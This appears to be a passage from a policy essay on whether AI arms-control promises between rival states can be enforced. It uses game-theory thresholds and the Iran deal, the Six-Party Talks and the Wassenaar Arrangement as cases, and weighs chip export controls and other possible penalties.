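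If a state's cheating goes undetected for three rounds, that state collects the extra 2 units three times before losing anything. Restraint then holds only if d³ is at least 0.5, so d must be at least about 0.79.

| Rounds of cheating before punishment | Lowest value of d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |

For a government with d at 0.7, permanent restraint is worth 10 units in today's terms. If its partner notices cheating after one round, cheating is worth only 7.3, so the government complies. If the partner takes three rounds to notice, cheating is worth 12.1, so the government gains by cheating even though the punishment is the same.

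False alarms do even more damage. Suppose any alarm ends the agreement for good, and consider only the checks on one of the two states. The good check from the earlier example, which catches 80 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest states, raises the threshold only to about 0.59. With the poor check, which catches 30 per cent and wrongly flags 20 per cent, honesty is not the better choice at any value of d. While the agreement lasts, a cheat gets 4 units a round more than it would after a collapse, and an honest state gets only 2 more. Honesty could therefore be the better choice only if cheating made a collapse more than twice as likely, but here cheating raises the chance only from 20 to 30 per cent. On these figures, harsher punishment cannot make up for checks as weak as those now available for nuclear software.

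Punishment doesn't need to be permanent, though. If a partner detects cheating immediately, withdraws its restraint for three rounds and then returns to the agreement, the threshold is about 0.54, only slightly higher than with permanent punishment. An honest state that had been wrongly accused would also regain its partner's restraint.

A government also values future rounds less if the agreement may not last. If it values the next round 0.9 times as much as the current one, but sees only an 80 per cent chance that its partner's next leader will keep the agreement, the effective value falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. That is enough to sustain cooperation if it expects cheating to be caught within two rounds, but not if detection takes three. A leader who expects AI to settle the rivalry within a few years has even less reason to worry about punishment after that.

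### The Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined a small group of parties with universal institutions. Iran negotiated it with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, compared with the roughly 90 per cent needed for a weapon, and to stockpile no more than 300 kilograms. The others agreed to lift sanctions. The IAEA inspected Iran's facilities, and the Security Council endorsed the deal. Nobody signed it, and the US State Department described it as a set of political commitments.

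The negotiators expected that Russia or China might one day veto a penalty on Iran, so they created a mechanism, known as snapback, to restore sanctions without a vote. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* explains that any participant could start a 30-day period by notifying the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The old UN sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

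But snapback could penalise only Iran, and the United States was the first to leave the deal. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. According to Wasil and colleagues, his administration objected that the deal restricted Iran's nuclear programme too little and did not cover its ballistic missiles or its part in regional conflicts. Iran had no way to penalise the United States for leaving. The deal only let it treat renewed sanctions as grounds for reducing its own compliance. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then exceeded them step by step, reaching 60 per cent enrichment in 2021.

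In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback. The Security Council adopted no resolution to keep the sanctions relief, and the UN sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned. They argue that the United States lost its right to use the mechanism by withdrawing from the deal, and that the three European governments lost theirs by violating it. They also say the sanctions ended for good when the Council's resolution expired on 18 October 2025.

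Russia and China have since stopped the Security Council from monitoring the sanctions on Iran. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel of experts that was supposed to report violations (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). They had already rejected eight candidates for the panel, and the committee in charge could not work because its members had not agreed on a chair. Snapback had protected the sanctions from a veto, but it did not prevent members from blocking the bodies needed to apply them. The British ambassador insisted that the sanctions still bind every UN member.

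France might now help to set up a monitoring team outside the UN, as a group of allies did after Russia ended the monitoring of North Korean sanctions in 2024. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) also reports that inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that the IAEA's board voted in September 2026 to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance. The agency can do no more than return the matter to governments that disagree about whether the previous penalty is in force.

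Supporters of small groups can fairly say that the Iran nuclear deal worked while its members kept to it. A few states agreed on detailed limits that no universal conference would have produced, and a neutral agency confirmed that Iran observed them. But they designed the penalty for Iran, the weakest member, and the United States left easily in 2018. Either side could leave an agreement between the United States and China just as easily.

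### The Six-Party Talks

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. That August, China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States began talks with it in Beijing. The six were close to an ideal group by Naím's test, because they included the state with the weapons programme, the neighbours it threatened and the powers that could reward or punish it.

In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes in return for energy, security assurances and better relations. The parties agreed to proceed "action for action", so that neither side would give much before the other had given something. Days earlier, while American diplomats were offering these rewards, the US Treasury had named a bank in Macau as a money-laundering concern, and the authorities there froze about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea treated this as a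 breach, stayed away from the talks and carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

The talks recovered in 2007. North Korea shut down its reactor at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil, admitted IAEA inspectors and got its money back. In June 2008 it blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras. But the parties could not agree on how to check North Korea's account of its nuclear material. The Americans wanted inspectors to take samples, which could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made, but it refused to put that in writing. The last round ended without agreement in December 2008.

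In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket. After the UN Security Council condemned the launch, North Korea left the six-party talks and expelled the inspectors. It tested another nuclear weapon in May, and the talks have not resumed.

Disagreement over checking broke up the talks, but the penalties had been weak from the start. North Korea already had little trade or diplomatic standing to lose. China supplied most of its fuel and could have hurt it badly, but feared that North Korea might collapse on its border. A small group can therefore have a member with enough leverage that won't use it because the penalty would hurt that member too. "Action for action" limited the losses when the talks failed, because the five had provided fuel and lifted some sanctions but still held most of the larger rewards.

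### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology. Its 42 members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, but not China. Like the Australia Group, it uses common control lists and national export licences, and makes decisions by consensus.

Most members regarded Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a breach of the arrangement's principles, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*. They could not expel Russia because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and Russia would have to agree to any change in membership. Wolf and Weinstein observe that this protects even a state that invades a fellow member. Russia has since used its position to block new controls, including some on emerging technologies.

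Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can still agree on technical changes. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries on lasers, cameras and ceramic materials, among other things. But Russia can block changes it considers harmful to its interests, and these are likely to include controls on the technology that matters most.

The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have avoided the veto by adopting controls nationally. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* recounts that in 2024 France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and several others adopted national controls on quantum computers, advanced semiconductors or both. The United States then allowed exports of some of these goods without individual licences to countries with equivalent rules. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that the number of governments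 adopting controls that had been discussed within the arrangement kept growing in 2025.

The EU took a similar route. Its common list had followed the decisions of the international groups, so a Russian veto in Wassenaar also kept items off the European list. In May 2025 the member states committed to additional controls outside the consensus, and the EU added them. On 19 November 2026 it extended the controls to more chips for data centres and more chipmaking equipment, according to The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). Russia's veto therefore did not prevent controls on the new items, and EU law bans their sale to Russia, with some exceptions.

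In the same update, the Australia Group, which does not include its main adversaries, Russia and China, was able to tighten its controls on automated DNA-making machines. It now covers machines that make continuous chains longer than 500 bases, the chemical letters of DNA, down from 1,500. But a buyer may still find a supplier in Russia or China. If allies want an AI agreement that includes a rival, they could reduce the risk of a Wassenaar-style block by writing a suspension procedure into the founding text that gives the accused state no vote. The rival might refuse to join on those terms, but the allies would find that out before relying on it.

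### What could be withdrawn over AI

None of the current AI commitments among rivals includes a penalty. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with their understanding on military AI. At the Shenzhen summit the three leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*, but Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration. If one of the three governments broke a commitment, the others would have to decide at that point how to respond.

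Chips are the most obvious thing for Washington to withhold, but it already withholds many of them. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released a rule against renting advanced computing power to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that gives such a company more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips.

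The chip export rule applies whether or not China keeps humans in charge of its weapons, so it gives China no reason to do so. To use chip sales to penalise a broken promise about AI, Washington would have to allow some sales on condition that China kept the promise. The H200 is the best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence, and TechRadar quotes Bessent as saying they have ordered few, so a threat to stop selling it would achieve little. Selling a better chip would give Washington more leverage, but it would also help the Chinese armed forces for as long as the sales continued.

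Companies can also get around chip controls through third countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies. Under the new rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk measures that could include import restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. This may close the gap, but penalising one rival then requires pressure on several countries that made no promise about AI. China can also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers in many countries need for magnets and electronics.

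Cutting off access to AI models is a weaker threat against China, because the leading American developers already refuse to serve it and Chinese companies have strong models of their own. The threat might work well against an ally. A government that let its DNA suppliers ignore screening could lose early access to unreleased models, which its testing institute needs. But shutting out those testers would make the group less safe, because a biological attack would not stop at that country's border. A better penalty would be to refuse to recognise certificates from that country's DNA suppliers. This would fall on the companies that had failed to screen, and they could end it by passing a test.

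Governments often cancel talks to show displeasure because it is quick and easy. China did so in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. In a dispute over AI, it would be a mistake to suspend the incident channel, which is most useful when the two sides trust each other least. They could agree beforehand to keep the channel open through any dispute and to suspend something less urgent instead, such as exchanges of testing methods. Even that has a drawback, since each side is safer if the other tests its software well.

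A state can always respond to a breach by committing the same one, and this needs no preparation. If China handed part of its warning system to a model that nobody could interpret, the United States could do the same. China might fear that response, but the world would then have two unreliable warning systems, and an accident with either could end any chance of restoring restraint. Withholding trade is safer than matching the breach, even if it hurts the rival less.

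### Whether a promise without penalties is worthless

Sceptics conclude that such promises are worth little, because a leader can drop them without breaking the law and a rival loses nothing by ignoring them. After the Shenzhen summit, Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the statement that nuclear war must never be fought but added, "We need much more than rhetoric," The Korea Times reported.

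Legal force would add less than this criticism implies. New START was a binding treaty, but when Russia suspended it in February 2023, the United States could do little more than respond in kind, such as by revoking Russian inspectors' visas that June. The Iran deal was not binding under American law, yet it had inspectors and a penalty that nobody could veto. A government deciding whether to cheat has more reason to consider how soon others will notice and what it will lose than whether the agreement is a treaty.

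After the suspension, the United States and Russia both said they would stay within New START's limits, though nobody could fully confirm that they did. If they kept their word, it was most likely because neither wanted to pay for a buildup that the other would match. Mutual interest can sustain a promise in this way without a court or a formal penalty.

Whether it does so depends on how much a state gains by cheating. In the repeated game, the payoff for being the only state to cheat was 5, and restraint held if d was at least 0.5. If that payoff were only 3.5, a d of 0.2 would be enough. If it were 9, d would have to be at least 0.75, even if cheating were detected immediately. If it were less than 3, a state would have no reason to cheat and no penalty would be necessary.

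The promise that a human will decide on nuclear use probably belongs in the last group. Few leaders would gain by handing that decision to a program, so they will probably keep the promise even without a penalty for breaking it. For the same reason, the promise changes little. A promise to keep machine learning out of one source of missile warning would be harder to keep. A general who believes the software gives faster and better warning sees a large gain from cheating, and a rival might not notice for years. Trust in the other side's good intentions is unlikely to be enough for such a promise.

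A state may be able to reduce its rival's temptation to cheat more easily than it can punish cheating. If tests showed Chinese and American officers that a warning model classifies sunlight on clouds as a missile launch, each side would have less to gain from secretly installing it. The two governments could share such results without giving up any chips, and each would want the other to believe the results.
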